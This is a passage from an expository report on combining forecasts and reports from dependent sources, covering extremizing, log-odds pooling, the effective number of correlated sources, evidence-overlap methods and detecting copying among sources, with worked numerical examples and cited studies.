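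Averaging solves only one of these problems. *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2022) analyzed four years of predictions from the Good Judgment Project. This research team recruited thousands of volunteers for a forecasting tournament sponsored by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. The paper used a statistical model to divide each aggregation method's gain in accuracy into three parts: less bias, less noise and better use of information. Simple averaging helped almost entirely by reducing noise. Prediction markets and more complex Bayesian methods also reduced bias and made better use of the crowd's information.

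Their explanation is that averaging treats disagreement as noise. If one forecaster says 60% and another says 90% because both made small mistakes with the same facts, the average is sensible. If the second forecaster has read a document that the first has not, averaging loses some of the information from that document. Disagreement usually has both causes, and one set of forecasts isn't enough to tell how much each contributes. But very large disagreement can occur only if there is some noise, and one of the Bayesian rules in the study uses this to estimate the minimum amount of noise.

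Noise is another reason to be cautious about large values of d. A forecaster who mistakes irrelevant facts for evidence may report a probability that is too extreme, and multiplying that forecaster's update makes the error larger.

### A model of partly shared evidence

Earlier researchers had mostly chosen how much to extremize by trial and error. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar wanted a model to explain how much is right. They imagine a large pool of small pieces of evidence, each equally likely to count for or against an event. The event happens if the whole pool adds up in its favor, so the prior is 50%.

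A forecaster sees only part of the pool. Write δ for the share of the pool that the forecaster has seen and x for the total of that part, on a scale where the total of the whole pool has a standard deviation of 1. The forecaster's probability is

p = Φ(x / √(1 − δ))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which gives the probability that the unseen evidence won't reverse the total. Someone who has seen 30% of the pool and found a total of 0.4 in favor reports 68%. As δ grows, less remains that could change the result, and forecasts move towards 0% or 100%.

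Suppose two forecasters have each seen 30% of the pool and both report 68%. The best combined forecast depends on how much of their evidence is the same:

| Share of each forecaster's evidence that the other has also seen | Best combined forecast |
|---|---|
| All | 68% |
| Half | 75% |
| None | 90% |

The last figure is higher than the 82% that comes from adding the two updates, so d would have to be about 2.8 with only two sources. The two forecasters' evidence doesn't overlap, but it isn't conditionally independent. If the event happened despite a bad total in one part of the pool, the rest must have been good, so once the outcome is known, each part gives information about the other. That makes agreement between the forecasters stronger evidence than agreement between two thermometers with independent errors.

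An aggregator seldom knows how much the forecasters' evidence overlaps, but the paper's most useful result requires little knowledge of this. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar average the forecasts on the normal-curve scale, which behaves much like log-odds. They compare this average with the forecast of someone who has seen all the evidence the forecasters used. They prove that if the forecasters have different amounts of evidence, the better-informed forecast is more likely than not to be further from 50% than the average and on the same side. Moving the average slightly away from 50% is therefore more likely to improve it than to make it worse.

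A simple case shows why unequal amounts of evidence matter. Suppose one forecaster has seen 40% of the pool, and the other has seen a quarter of that same evidence, or 10% of the pool. The second forecaster has nothing to add, so the ideal answer is the first forecaster's. The average is less extreme than that answer whenever the first forecaster is further from 50% than the second. People with more evidence usually are, and in this example it happens 78% of the time. In the other 22%, the second forecaster has seen a misleadingly one-sided sample, and extremizing makes the average worse.

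The theorem shows only that a small amount of extremizing is more likely to help than not, with a probability that can be barely above one half. It doesn't show that a factor of 2 is better than a factor of 1. It also assumes that the forecasters are calibrated and, for simplicity, that the prior is 50%.

The model suggests extremizing more, with a larger d, when there are more forecasters, when they know more and when their evidence is more varied, and less when they work together or use the same materials. This fits findings from the Good Judgment Project, where teams of "superforecasters", chosen for their earlier results, often needed little or no extremizing. Team members were well informed and shared what they found, so each forecast already contained most of what the team knew.

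### The prior as the reference point

Early work defined extremizing as a move towards 0% or 100%, whichever is nearer. *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean* (2016) describes it more precisely as a move away from a prior probability. The two definitions agree only if the prior is 50%.

If two independent sources report the same probability for the earlier event with a 10% prior, adding their updates to the prior doubles the average update. Many published formulas instead double the reported log-odds, which amounts to assuming a 50% prior.

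| Both sources report | Doubling away from the 10% prior | Doubling away from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.4% | 0.3% |
| 10% | 10% | 1.2% |
| 30% | 62% | 16% |
| 60% | 95% | 69% |

The two rules move the probability in opposite directions whenever the average report lies between the prior and 50%, as it does when both sources report 30%. If both report the 10% prior, neither has learned anything, but doubling away from 50% still cuts the probability to about 1%.

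Baron and colleagues' two causes also pull the average towards different points. Random error pushes an average of probabilities towards 50% whatever the prior is, because the scale ends at 0 and 100%. Missing information leaves the average too close to the prior. If the prior is 10% and the average is 30%, correcting for random error lowers the estimate, while correcting for missing information raises it. An aggregator can avoid most of this conflict by averaging log-odds, where random errors tend to cancel, and then extremizing away from the prior.

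Researchers who have past forecasts and outcomes can estimate the reference point instead of assuming it. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* (2022) describes a common recalibration method, which multiplies the log-odds by a slope and adds an intercept. Extremizing has the same form, with slope d and intercept (1 − d) × prior log-odds, so researchers can calculate the reference point from the fitted slope and intercept. The reference point is the one probability that the correction leaves unchanged, and setting the intercept to zero fixes it at 50%.

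For a new question with no such record, an aggregator has to find a prior elsewhere. It could use the rate at which similar events happen, or what the same forecasters said before the latest evidence came in. Asking the sources for their priors is more direct, but few forecasting projects have done it. The Good Judgment Project did not routinely collect priors, so Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues had to use 50% as the prior in the Bayesian rule that needed one.

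### A factor for unknown overlap

Neyman and Roughgarden ask what an aggregator should do when it knows the prior but not how the sources' evidence is related. They look for the extremizing factor that performs best in its worst case. A rule's guarantee is the aggregator's performance in the situation least favorable to that rule.

They score a rule by the share of the possible improvement it achieves. The possible improvement is how much lower the expected squared error would be for someone who had all the experts' evidence than for someone who knew only the prior. A rule that achieves half of that improvement scores 50%.

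No rule can guarantee anything unless the opponent is restricted in some way. Suppose two experts each see a separate fair coin flip, and the claim is that the flips differ. Each expert will always say 50%, although together they know the answer. Every update is zero, so multiplying the updates by d has no effect. Neyman and Roughgarden exclude cases like this by requiring the experts' signals (the evidence each has seen) to be substitutes. Loosely, this means that the more evidence you already have, the less another expert's evidence is worth. Two copies of the same document are perfect substitutes, because the second adds nothing to the first. The requirement rules out evidence like the two halves of a password, where each half is worth more once you have the other.

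Ordinary diminishing returns are too weak a condition. In one counterexample, a dealer splits a secret among the experts so that a certain number of them must combine their pieces to learn anything. That number is random, so each additional expert has the same average value, which satisfies the condition. But usually every expert's forecast is useless, and no rule can beat picking one expert at random. The argument for extremizing therefore relies on a stronger condition, which compares any two groups of experts. If both groups learn one more person's evidence, the first group must be able to predict what the second group believes at least as well as before.

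Under this condition, the experts either disagree substantially or are already fairly accurate. The squared error of an average equals the experts' average squared error minus an amount that grows with their disagreement. So averaging helps a lot if they disagree, and if they don't, each forecast was good to begin with. Extremizing from the prior improves on this guarantee. For n experts, the factor is

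d = n × (√(3n² − 3n + 1) − 2) / (n² − n − 1)

| Experts | Factor d | Guarantee from averaging | Guarantee from extremizing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.29 | 71% | 76% |
| 3 | 1.42 | 52% | 60% |
| 4 | 1.48 | 41% | 49% |
| 5 | 1.53 | 34% | 41% |
| 7 | 1.58 | 25% | 31% |

In the earlier example of US growth, the historical average was 3% and the mean of three forecasts was 1.3%. Multiplying the gap between them by 1.42 gives a forecast of about 0.6%.

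The factor rises with the number of experts but never exceeds √3, or about 1.73, even though a hundred independent experts would justify a factor of 100. It stays low because too large a factor can do much more harm than too small a one. In one of the paper's models, ten experts either all have the same evidence or each have a separate part. Plain averaging achieves all of the possible improvement over ignoring the experts in the first case and 19% of it in the second. A factor of 10 is perfect if the evidence is separate, but if it is all the same, the squared error is 81 times as large as it would be if the experts were ignored. A factor of about 1.8 achieves 33% of the possible improvement in both cases.

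For two experts, 76% is the best guarantee any rule can give, even if the aggregator knows exactly how often each pair of forecasts occurs. Without the prior, no rule can guarantee much more than plain averaging does. To do much better, the aggregator has to ask the experts for something other than forecasts. *Robust forecast aggregation via additional queries* (Frongillo, Monroe and colleagues, 2025) studies experts with independent pieces of evidence, some of which several experts have seen. It shows that structured follow-up questions can recover the best possible answer even in the worst case, and that the error falls in proportion to the number of questions.

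The theorem behind the factor of 1.73 is about averaging estimates of a quantity under squared error. It could apply directly to probabilities, where the extremized result can go above 100% and need trimming. People often apply the factor to log-odds instead, which is an extrapolation that has to be justified by how well it works. A worst-case factor can also be far too small for a group whose evidence is known to be separate.

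### Tests on human forecasts

The best-known evidence for extremizing comes from geopolitical forecasting. In *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014) collected probabilities from more than 1,300 experts on 69 events. Their rule works on log-odds and has one adjustable parameter that sets how far to extremize. It was more accurate than several widely used alternatives. Although the study included many experts, the extremizing factor has to work across events, and 69 is a fairly small sample of events.

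*Forecast Aggregation via Recalibration* (Turner and colleagues, 2014) compared several ways of correcting forecasts before or after averaging them. The best of the simpler methods corrected each forecast first and then averaged the log-odds. Its Brier score was 26.7% better than that of a simple average, and it did better on 86% of the problems. Not all of this gain is evidence for the four-premise argument, since some of it may come from using log-odds and some from correcting individual forecasters' habits, such as giving unlikely events too much probability.

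Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar tested their own model on 44 superforecasters and 123 events from the second year of the tournament, with about 24 forecasts for each event. Their method uses only the forecasts to estimate how much the forecasters know and how much of that knowledge overlaps. It had a Brier score of 0.123, compared with 0.128 for the logarithmic pool and 0.132 for the average probability. Always stating the overall frequency would have scored 0.152. They present this as an illustration, not a thorough evaluation. The result also calls for caution because only 23 of the events (19%) happened, while the model has a prior of 50%. When most events don't happen, a rule that pushes low probabilities lower will often look good even if the forecasters had little separate evidence.

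Results from Metaculus, the public forecasting site, are more mixed. In one comparison of about 850 resolved yes-or-no questions, half of which had at least 78 forecasters, an extremized pool did slightly but consistently worse than the plain logarithmic pool. Another forum user then reran the comparison on recent questions with a smaller extremizing factor of 1.5, and the extremized pool did better.

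A later test on 899 questions used Neyman and Roughgarden's factor, which has the advantage that nobody had fitted it to the data. These are the results when recent forecasts get more weight, with lower scores being better in both columns:

| Rule | Brier score | Logarithmic loss |
|---|---|---|
| Average of probabilities | 0.122 | 0.392 |
| Median | 0.121 | 0.381 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.116 | 0.370 |
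| Factor of 1.55, from 50% | 0.111 | 0.350 |
| Neyman and Roughgarden's factor, from 50% | 0.111 | 0.351 |
| Neyman and Roughgarden's factor, from 36% | 0.106 | 0.340 |

The tester chose 1.55 because it worked best on these questions, and the theoretical factor did almost exactly as well. Changing the reference point to 36%, the share of these questions that ended in "yes", improved the results further, by more than half as much as extremizing did. Nobody could have known that share exactly in advance, although it seems to have been fairly steady over time. Giving recent forecasts more weight helped more than either change, reducing the logarithmic loss of the plain logarithmic pool from 0.410 to 0.370.

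The person who had run the first comparison remained a critic of extremizing. They objected that unless forecasts are perfectly calibrated, some factor will always improve them in hindsight. By Metaculus's own measure, its crowd was 22% underconfident before 2020 but only 4% underconfident afterward. Most of the apparent benefit could therefore come from old questions, and a factor fitted to them would be too large for new ones. The critic tried choosing the factor from the latest 100 resolved questions and applying it to the next ones. Over roughly the last 200 questions, this scored better than the plain logarithmic pool and the median, but by too little to matter.

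The critic also pointed out that Metaculus forecasters can see the crowd's forecast before making their own. Many of them will have moved towards it or gone beyond it, which violates the fourth premise. Extremizing makes more sense when forecasters work separately and submit their answers privately. It makes the least sense for a betting market, where each trader responds to a price that already reflects the other traders' information.

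## How much a further report adds when sources share an origin

An aggregator that knows how its sources' errors are related can calculate the extremizing factor instead of fitting it to past forecasts. The calculation starts from how much one more report adds to the existing ones.

Suppose a town wants to know the level of its reservoir and has a blurred photograph of the gauge on the dam wall. An engineer reads the level from the photograph as 41.2 meters. A second report could be a copy of the engineer's figure, someone else's reading of the same photograph, or a reading from a gauge on the far bank.

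The copy adds nothing. Another reading of the photograph helps a little, because averaging two readings reduces the error from the blur. But if the gauge has slipped by half a meter, no number of readings will correct for it. A reading from the other gauge adds as much as the engineer's did, if the two gauges' errors are unrelated.

Bara warns against treating everything from one origin as a single report. The first reading of a document may miss information, some of which later readings can recover. But reports derived from the document alone can't hold more information about the claim than it does. A language model's paraphrase may not be a pure copy, because a model that is only supposed to reword a report may correct or supplement it with something from its training data.

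### The effective number of sources

In the reservoir example, each reading of the photograph is the truth plus two errors:

report = truth + shared error + private error

The shared error comes from the gauge and is the same in every reading. The private error comes from the individual reader. Write σ² for the variance of the shared error and ν² for the variance of the private error, so that one report has a total error variance of σ² + ν². Averaging m reports leaves the shared error as it was and divides the private variance by m:

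error variance of the average = σ² + ν²/m

Now let ρ be the shared part of one report's error variance, σ²/(σ² + ν²). This is also the correlation between the errors of any two reports. The effective number of sources is how many independent reports would have an equally accurate average. To find it, divide the error variance of one report by that of the average:

effective number = (σ² + ν²) / (σ² + ν²/m) = m / [1 + ρ(m − 1)]

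Ten reports with ρ = 0.5 are worth 10/5.5, or about 1.8 independent ones.

| ρ | 2 reports | 5 reports | 10 reports | 100 reports | Ceiling (1/ρ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.82 | 3.57 | 5.26 | 9.17 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.54 | 2.27 | 2.70 | 3.26 | 3.33 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.67 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.22 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

The ceiling exists because averaging more reports reduces the private errors but not the shared error. With ρ = 0.5, the tenth report adds less than 0.02 of an independent report, while a report from a separate origin would add one. An assistant with time for one more search should therefore usually look for a new origin. At this ρ, sixteen reports from one origin count as 1.9 independent reports, while sixteen spread evenly over four separate origins count as 6.4.

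Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, studied estimates with correlated, normally distributed errors and found the upper limits on their precision and value "remarkably low". By their formula, an additional correlated expert adds "usually very little", in the words of Morrison and Schmittlein (1991) in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have*. Survey researchers make the same correction for correlation, which Bara traces to Kish (1965), because ten people from one village tell a pollster less about a country than ten people from ten villages. The exact formula assumes that all reports are equally accurate and all pairs equally correlated. Jacobs (1995), in *Methods for Combining Experts' Probability Assessments*, shows that a group of dependent experts is worth the same number of independent experts or fewer, but that in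 some cases we can only put bounds on that number.

It is easy to overestimate ρ by using the correlation between reports instead of the correlation between their errors. If two gauges have unrelated errors, and the variance of the water level over the year is four times that of each gauge's error, their readings have a correlation of 0.8. An aggregator who used 0.8 as ρ would count ten such gauges as about 1.2 independent gauges, when the correct count is ten.

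The readers' own errors can also be related. Several sub-agents that run on one language model may misread a table in the same way. If γ is the correlation between their reading errors, that fraction of the private variance behaves like shared error:

ρ = (σ² + γν²) / (σ² + ν²)

When the two variances are equal, raising γ from 0 to 0.5 raises ρ from 0.5 to 0.75 and lowers the ceiling from 2 reports to 1.33. Bara estimated γ at about 0.72 for a small language model that read short business memos. With the error variances from that experiment, the ceiling is about 1.2 reports, but it would be 3 if the reading errors were independent. Adding sub-agents or varying their prompts can't remove an error that all the sub-agents make.

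### The effective number as an extremizing factor

Under similar assumptions, the same number is also the right extremizing factor for yes-or-no claims. Suppose several detectors check a pipe for a leak. Each gives a signal that averages +1 if the pipe is leaking and −1 if it isn't, with normally distributed errors of variance v. By Bayes' rule, a signal of x adds 2x/v to the log-odds of a leak.

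If every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the average of m signals works like a single signal with a smaller error variance, v[1 + ρ(m − 1)]/m. Writing x̄ for the average signal, the combined update is

combined update = (2x̄/v) × m / [1 + ρ(m − 1)]

The first part, 2x̄/v, is the average of the separate updates. The rest is the effective number of sources, so d equals that number. As ρ rises from 0 to 1, the rule moves from the multiplicative pool to the logarithmic pool.

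If the prior is 50% and ten sources have average log-odds corresponding to 70%, the combined probability is 82% when ρ = 0.5. Adding all ten updates would give 99.98%. Easwaran and colleagues' example of five sources worth three corresponds to a ρ of 1/6. Neyman and Roughgarden's factor, which never exceeds 1.73, would suit a very large group of such sources if ρ were about 0.58.

If the origins' errors are unrelated, the aggregator can calculate an update for each origin and add the updates. In the earlier example, an assistant has seven reports that descend from one agency story and an eighth from a database of company filings. Suppose the prior is 50%, the seven reports all put the chance of a missed payment at 70%, and the filings put it at 30%. If ρ is 0.5 among the seven, they are worth 1.75 independent reports, and the eighth cancels one of these. The remaining 0.75 of a report gives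 65%, whereas treating all eight as independent gives 99.4%.

Errors can also offset each other. If one detector reads high in damp weather and the other reads low, ρ is negative, and the effective number of detectors is larger than the actual number. With ρ = −0.3, two detectors are equivalent to 2.9 independent ones. Similarly, in Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar's model, two forecasters with entirely separate evidence justified a factor of 2.8.

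### Yes-or-no reports

Many reports give an answer rather than a measurement, as when an article states that a firm has missed a payment without giving a probability. Shao and colleagues calculated the exact value of such reports in a model where they all repeat one source's answer. The source may be wrong, and each report sometimes flips its answer by mistake. Each report is right 65% of the time. The dependence, δ, is the correlation between whether one report is right and whether another is.

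The reports are independent at δ = 0, where all the errors happen in the reporting, but at δ = 1 all the errors come from the source, so any three reports are identical.

| Dependence δ | How often the source is right | Exact value of three agreeing reports | Value by the Gaussian formula | Probability, from a 50% prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 3 | 3 | 86% |
| 0.3 | 74.9% | 1.70 | 1.88 | 74% |
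| 0.6 | 68.8% | 1.27 | 1.36 | 69% |
| 1 | 65% | 1 | 1 | 65% |

At δ = 0.3, the second agreeing report adds 0.53 times as much as an independent report would, and the third adds 0.18 times as much. At δ = 0.6, the second adds 0.24 times as much and the third 0.03.

The exact values are lower than the Gaussian ones because a yes-or-no answer carries little information. After two or three agreeing reports, the aggregator is fairly sure what the source's answer was, and more reports can't show whether that answer was right. At δ = 0.3, the source is right 74.9% of the time, so no number of agreeing reports can raise the probability above 74.9%. That limit equals 1.77 independent reports, and three agreeing reports already provide 1.70. In the Gaussian case, the limit at the same correlation is 3.33, because a gauge reading has many possible values and each new look at the photograph still narrows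 it down.

When a source's reports disagree, a "yes" and a "no" cancel exactly, so two yeses and one no count as one full yes at any dependence below 1. The Gaussian formula would reduce this to 0.63 of a report at δ = 0.3. For yes-or-no reports, then, the Gaussian discount is too small when the reports agree and too large when they split, and changing d can't fix both errors.

Shao and colleagues also calculated how well simpler rules do when there are two sources with three reports each. The figures are the expected increase in the Brier score compared with the exact answer:

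| Rule | δ = 0 | δ = 0.3 | δ = 0.6 | δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count every report in full | 0 | 0.0092 | 0.0209 | 0.0296 |
| Count only each source's first report | 0.0447 | 0.0235 | 0.0117 | 0 |
| Count each source's majority answer once | 0.0188 | 0.0052 | 0.0012 | 0 |

At δ = 0.3, keeping only the first report avoids double counting but does more harm than double counting would. Taking the majority answer is much better, because it uses all three reports to infer the source's answer. An aggregator should therefore read every report that descends from an origin, even if it counts that origin only once.

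### Reconstructing the evidence

An aggregator that can find out what its sources observed may not need to estimate ρ. *Resolute and Correlated Bayesians* (Babic, Gaba and colleagues, 2025) proposes an "evidence-first" method, in which the aggregator lists the observations behind each source's probability and counts each observation once before calculating a combined probability. The method extends an approach from *Combining Overlapping Information* (Clemen, 1987).

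They introduce it with an example of two people and a coin. Ahmed has seen 100 tosses, of which 30 were heads, and Beatrice has seen 10, of which 3 were heads, so both put the chance of heads at 30%. Together they have seen 110 tosses if none overlap, but only 100 if Beatrice's ten were among Ahmed's. The combined estimate is 30% either way, but the next few tosses should change it slightly less if they have seen 110.

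Overlap can also change the estimate. Babic and colleagues' main example is about a television developer's successes and failures, but the same arithmetic applies to a coin. Ahmed and Beatrice each see eight tosses, of which Ahmed sees six heads and Beatrice sees two. Before the tosses, both thought every possible bias equally likely, which affects their estimates as if they had already seen one head and one tail. Ahmed's probability of heads on the next toss is therefore 7/10, and Beatrice's is 3/10.

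They then compare notes and find that they saw two of the same tosses, both tails. Between them they have seen 14 different tosses, with eight heads and six tails. Adding one head and one tail for the prior gives 9/16, or 56%. In general, with this prior,

probability of heads = (h₁ + h₂ − shared heads + 1) / (n₁ + n₂ − shared tosses + 2)

where h₁ and h₂ are the heads each person saw and n₁ and n₂ are the tosses. The prior goes in once, as it does in the multiplicative pool.

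With a 50% prior, the linear, logarithmic and multiplicative pools all give 50% here. They count the two shared tails twice, which makes the estimate too low. If the shared tosses had both been heads, the right answer would have been 44%. The correction depends on which way the shared evidence points, which an aggregator can't work out from only the two probabilities and the amount of overlap.

The method also shows how much evidence the combined figure is based on. If Ahmed and Beatrice watch three more tosses and all are tails, their estimate falls from 56% to 47%. If the 56% had been based on twice as much evidence, counting the prior, it would have fallen only to 51%.

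The multiplicative pool extremizes forecasts of a coin toss too much, as it did with Neyman's first coin. If Ahmed and Beatrice had each seen six heads in eight separate tosses, both would report 70%. Combining their tosses would give an estimate of 13/18, or 72%, but the multiplicative pool would give 84%. If two forecasters each had 1,000 observations and estimated 10%, Babic and colleagues' method would give about 10% and the multiplicative pool about 1%.

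The method needs sources that can list their evidence. Two reviews of a drug usually name the trials they cover, so an assistant can count each trial once. When another model gives only a forecast, the assistant can't tell which evidence is shared. Babic and colleagues suggest using the method in such cases to find the range of reasonable answers. For example, if two people both report 70% and have equal amounts of evidence, but nobody knows how much of it they share, the combined probability can be anywhere from 54% to 82%.

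Leaving out the prior, two sources that each see seven heads in ten coin tosses each report a 70% chance of heads. The combined estimate is lowest, at 54%, if they saw the same seven heads but different tails, because there were then seven heads and six tails in total. It is highest, at 82%, if they saw the same three tails but different heads, which makes 14 heads and three tails. The range is narrower near 0% and 100%. For example, two reports of 95% allow anything from 90% to 97%.

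### When dependent evidence is stronger

Philosophers of science discuss the variety-of-evidence thesis, which holds that more varied evidence supports a hypothesis more strongly if everything else is equal. The thesis has exceptions, and similarly, independent sources are sometimes worse than dependent ones.

One exception, due to the philosophers Bovens and Hartmann, involves a device that may not work. Suppose the claim has a prior probability of 50%, and the device has a 10% chance of being perfectly accurate. Otherwise it gives positive results at random, 30% of the time. One positive result raises the probability of the claim to 58%. A second positive raises it to 65% if it comes from another such device, but to 69% if it comes from the same one. *The problem of dependency* (Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado, 2025) explains that repeated positives are evidence that the device isn't just producing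 noise. In this example, two positives from the same device raise the chance that it works from 10% to 38%.

The result depends on how a faulty device behaves. Claveau and Grenier, in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, argue that faults are often systematic, so a device biased towards positive results gives one every time. A second positive from the same device then adds nothing, and the probability stays at 58%, while two separate devices still give 65%. They prove that in their model, fully independent reliability always gives more support than fully shared reliability, other things being equal. Asking one language model the same question twice is often closer to the systematic case, since the model may repeat its mistake.

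They also find their own exceptions, which concern what the sources test. Imagine a disease with two symptoms. Each symptom occurs in 33% of patients and 1% of other people, independently of the other symptom. An examiner has a 75% chance of being reliable. An unreliable examiner always reports "present" or always reports "absent", and is twice as likely to be the kind that reports "absent". If the probability of disease starts at 50%, a report that the first symptom is present raises it to 79%. If the same examiner rechecks that symptom and reports it present a second time, the probability stays at 79%. If the examiner instead reports that the second symptom is present too, the probability falls to 67%.

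The more varied evidence is weaker because only about one patient in nine has both symptoms. Two reports of "present" therefore raise the probability that this examiner always reports "present" from 8% to 67%. Using separate examiners doesn't entirely remove the effect. In another of Claveau and Grenier's cases, with less reliable examiners and rarer symptoms, two examiners who report the same symptom raise the probability to 85%, and two who report different symptoms raise it to 79%.

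Such reversals cover 28% of the possible settings in Claveau and Grenier's model when the reports share an examiner and 18% when they don't. These percentages don't show how often reversals happen in practice, since real cases aren't spread evenly over the settings. But a reversal requires a test that avoids false positives better than it catches true cases, and Claveau and Grenier cite a review that found most medical screening tests are like this.

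Another exception arises when sources talk to each other. In *Integrating dependent evidence* (Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado, 2018), two experts, Bailey and Campbell, investigate whether sabotage caused a plane crash. The prior probability of sabotage is 50%, and each expert working alone is wrong 20% of the time. In the dependent version, Bailey reads Campbell's report before writing a second one. This cuts Bailey's error rate to 10% if Campbell is right and raises it to 40% if Campbell is wrong.

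| Reports received | Bailey worked alone | Bailey read Campbell's report |
|---|---|---|
| Bailey reports sabotage, Campbell's report not yet received | 80% | 84% |
| Bailey reports sabotage, Campbell reports none | 50% | 60% |
| Both report sabotage | 94% | 90% |

Bailey's report is more reliable by itself in the dependent version because it already includes some of Campbell's evidence. Disagreement is also more informative in that version, since Bailey has seen Campbell's conclusion and still rejected it. Agreement is more informative when the reports are independent, because otherwise Bailey may have copied Campbell's mistake.

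The size of these advantages depends on the assumed error rates, and Pilditch and colleagues say how to set them is an open question. They also asked 200 people to estimate how Campbell's report would affect Bailey. The median estimates were that Bailey errs 15% of the time when Campbell is right and 36% when Campbell is wrong. With those rates, the 84% in the table falls to 81% and the 60% to 52%, so the benefit of reading the other report almost disappears.

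## Whether reports alone reveal that they share an origin

To discount dependent reports, an aggregator needs a value for ρ, or at least a list of which reports share an origin. Often it has neither and must work from the reports alone. In Neyman's example of two coin observers, identical reports can justify different answers. Bara proves how large the resulting unavoidable error is in a very simple case, with two reports and a known error rate.

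### Two reports that agree

Suppose a claim has a prior of 50%. Two sources are each right 70% of the time, whether or not the claim is true, and both report that it is true. Either the second source copied the first, or the two judged independently. The proof has four steps:

1. If the second source copied, its report was certain to match the first and adds nothing. The odds are 0.7 to 0.3, which is a probability of 70%.
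2. If the sources judged independently, both report "true" in 49% of cases when the claim is true (0.7 × 0.7) and in 9% when it is false (0.3 × 0.3). The odds are 49:9, which is 84.5%.
3. A rule that uses only the reports and the 70% accuracy has the same inputs in both cases, so it must give the same answer in both.
4. The two correct answers are 14.5 percentage points apart. Wherever the rule's answer lies, its distances from them add up to at least 14.5 points, so one of the distances is at least 7.2 points.

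The rule with the smallest worst error answers 77.2%, which is 7.2 points off in both cases. Picking the answer at random doesn't help, because the average errors in the two cases still add up to at least 14.5 points. For sources that are right with probability p, the unavoidable error is

p(1 − p)(2p − 1) / (2[p² + (1 − p)²])

This never exceeds about 7.5 points, but only because there are just two reports. If ten sources with 70% accuracy agree, the correct answer is 70% when the other nine copied the first and 99.98% when all ten judged independently. Any rule that gives the same answer in both cases must be off by at least about 15 points in one of them. An aggregator given the rate of copying can average over the possibilities, but its answer will still differ from that of somebody who knew the reports' origins.

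### What a longer record can reveal

The proof concerns a single question. If the same two sources answer many questions, a pure copier will agree with the original every time, while independent sources with 70% accuracy will agree 58% of the time (49% both right, 9% both wrong). Independent sources would agree ten times in a row about once in 230 tries, so a short record of past answers is enough to detect exact copying.

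Partial copying is harder to detect, but shared mistakes help reveal it. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2015), in *Data Fusion*, give an example in which five databases list the employers of five researchers. Two of the databases copied a third, and a majority vote among the five gets three of the researchers' employers wrong. The shared errors are the main evidence of copying, because independent sources can agree on the one correct employer but seldom choose the same wrong one out of many.

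Suppose two databases are each right for 80% of entries, each entry has ten possible wrong values, and a copier would copy half of its entries. Dong and colleagues' formulas then multiply the odds of copying by only 1.1 for each shared correct value, by 25 for each shared wrong value, and by one half for each disagreement. For yes-or-no claims, which have only one possible wrong answer, a shared mistake multiplies the odds by only 3.

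This method requires some estimate of which values are wrong, so Dong and colleagues' program alternates between estimating the true values and estimating which sources copied. The method also assumes that independent sources rarely make the same mistake. Two language models with similar training may make the same mistake even if neither has seen the other's answer. If the program inferred copying from this, it would be wrong, but an aggregator would still be right to give their agreement less weight.

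If nobody knows how accurate the sources are, even an unlimited record of their answers may not reveal whether they share an origin. Two models might answer thousands of yes-or-no questions, half of which have "yes" as the correct answer, and agree on 82% of them. Each model might be right 90% of the time, with independent errors, so that both are right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%. Or each might be right only 70% of the time, with both right on 61% and both wrong on 21%. If errors are equally likely in either direction, each combination of answers is as common in the first case as in the second. Yet when the models agree, the probability that their answer is correct is 98.8% in the first case and 74.4% in the second.

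Chang and Zhang (2026), in *Multi-Agent Screening*, prove a more general result for any number of AI agents. If the agents share a representation of each item, and their answers depend on the truth only through that representation, then no statistic of the answers can distinguish a correct consensus from a mistaken one. In their example, three AI reviewers nominate 200 of 1,000 papers for a conference. The nominations alone are equally consistent with human experts accepting all 200 and with human experts accepting none.

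Checking outcomes resolves this. If experts judge the 200 nominated papers, the organizers learn how many nominations were right. To learn what the reviewers missed, the organizers also need judgments on papers that nobody nominated. Chang and Zhang calculate that a random sample of 192 of the other 800 is enough to estimate what share of all submissions are missed papers, to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence. The sample doesn't need to grow with the number of AI reviewers.

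Some methods try to work without known outcomes. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analyzes scores that several language models give to many pieces of text. Under certain assumptions, its method can separate the factors that influence several models' scores at once, such as a text's quality and its length. By default, it treats the factor with the strongest shared influence as quality, so it would label length as quality if length had the stronger shared influence. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human ratings as one remedy.

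### Processing and new evidence

An aggregator that cannot tell how reports are related may still know that they all came from one document. If the truth affects the reports only through that document, the reports can't carry more information about the truth than the document does. Bara derives this limit from the data-processing inequality, a standard theorem of information theory. Anyone who had the document could produce similar reports from it, using random numbers for any random element, so receiving the reports can't improve that person's decisions.

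Bara uses the term "epistemic Sybil" for a report that adds nothing to those already in hand. The name comes from Sybil attacks, in which one participant in a computer network poses as many. An honest summary of a report can also be an epistemic Sybil, so the term does not imply deception.

The theorem treats information as available even if extracting it would take enormous computation. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues argue in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) that this makes it a poor guide to what a real reader can learn. A company's accounts may imply that it can't pay its debts, and a reader who can't follow the accounts will learn a lot from a good analysis of them. But a second analysis that only repeats the first one's reasoning doesn't make the accounts any more reliable.

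The theorem also does not apply when a model adds knowledge from its training, for example by correcting a wrong dose in an article about a drug. Bara concludes that nobody can certify that a model's paraphrase adds no new evidence without assuming that the model's training adds nothing relevant to the claim.

It is hard to predict whether a model will use what it knows. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing but Not Correcting*, gave eight models 300 false claims, first alone and then inside routine task requests that discouraged unrequested comments. The models corrected 80% to 99% of the claims when they appeared alone, but only 10% to 80% when they appeared inside task requests. GPT-5.1's rate fell from 96% to 10%.

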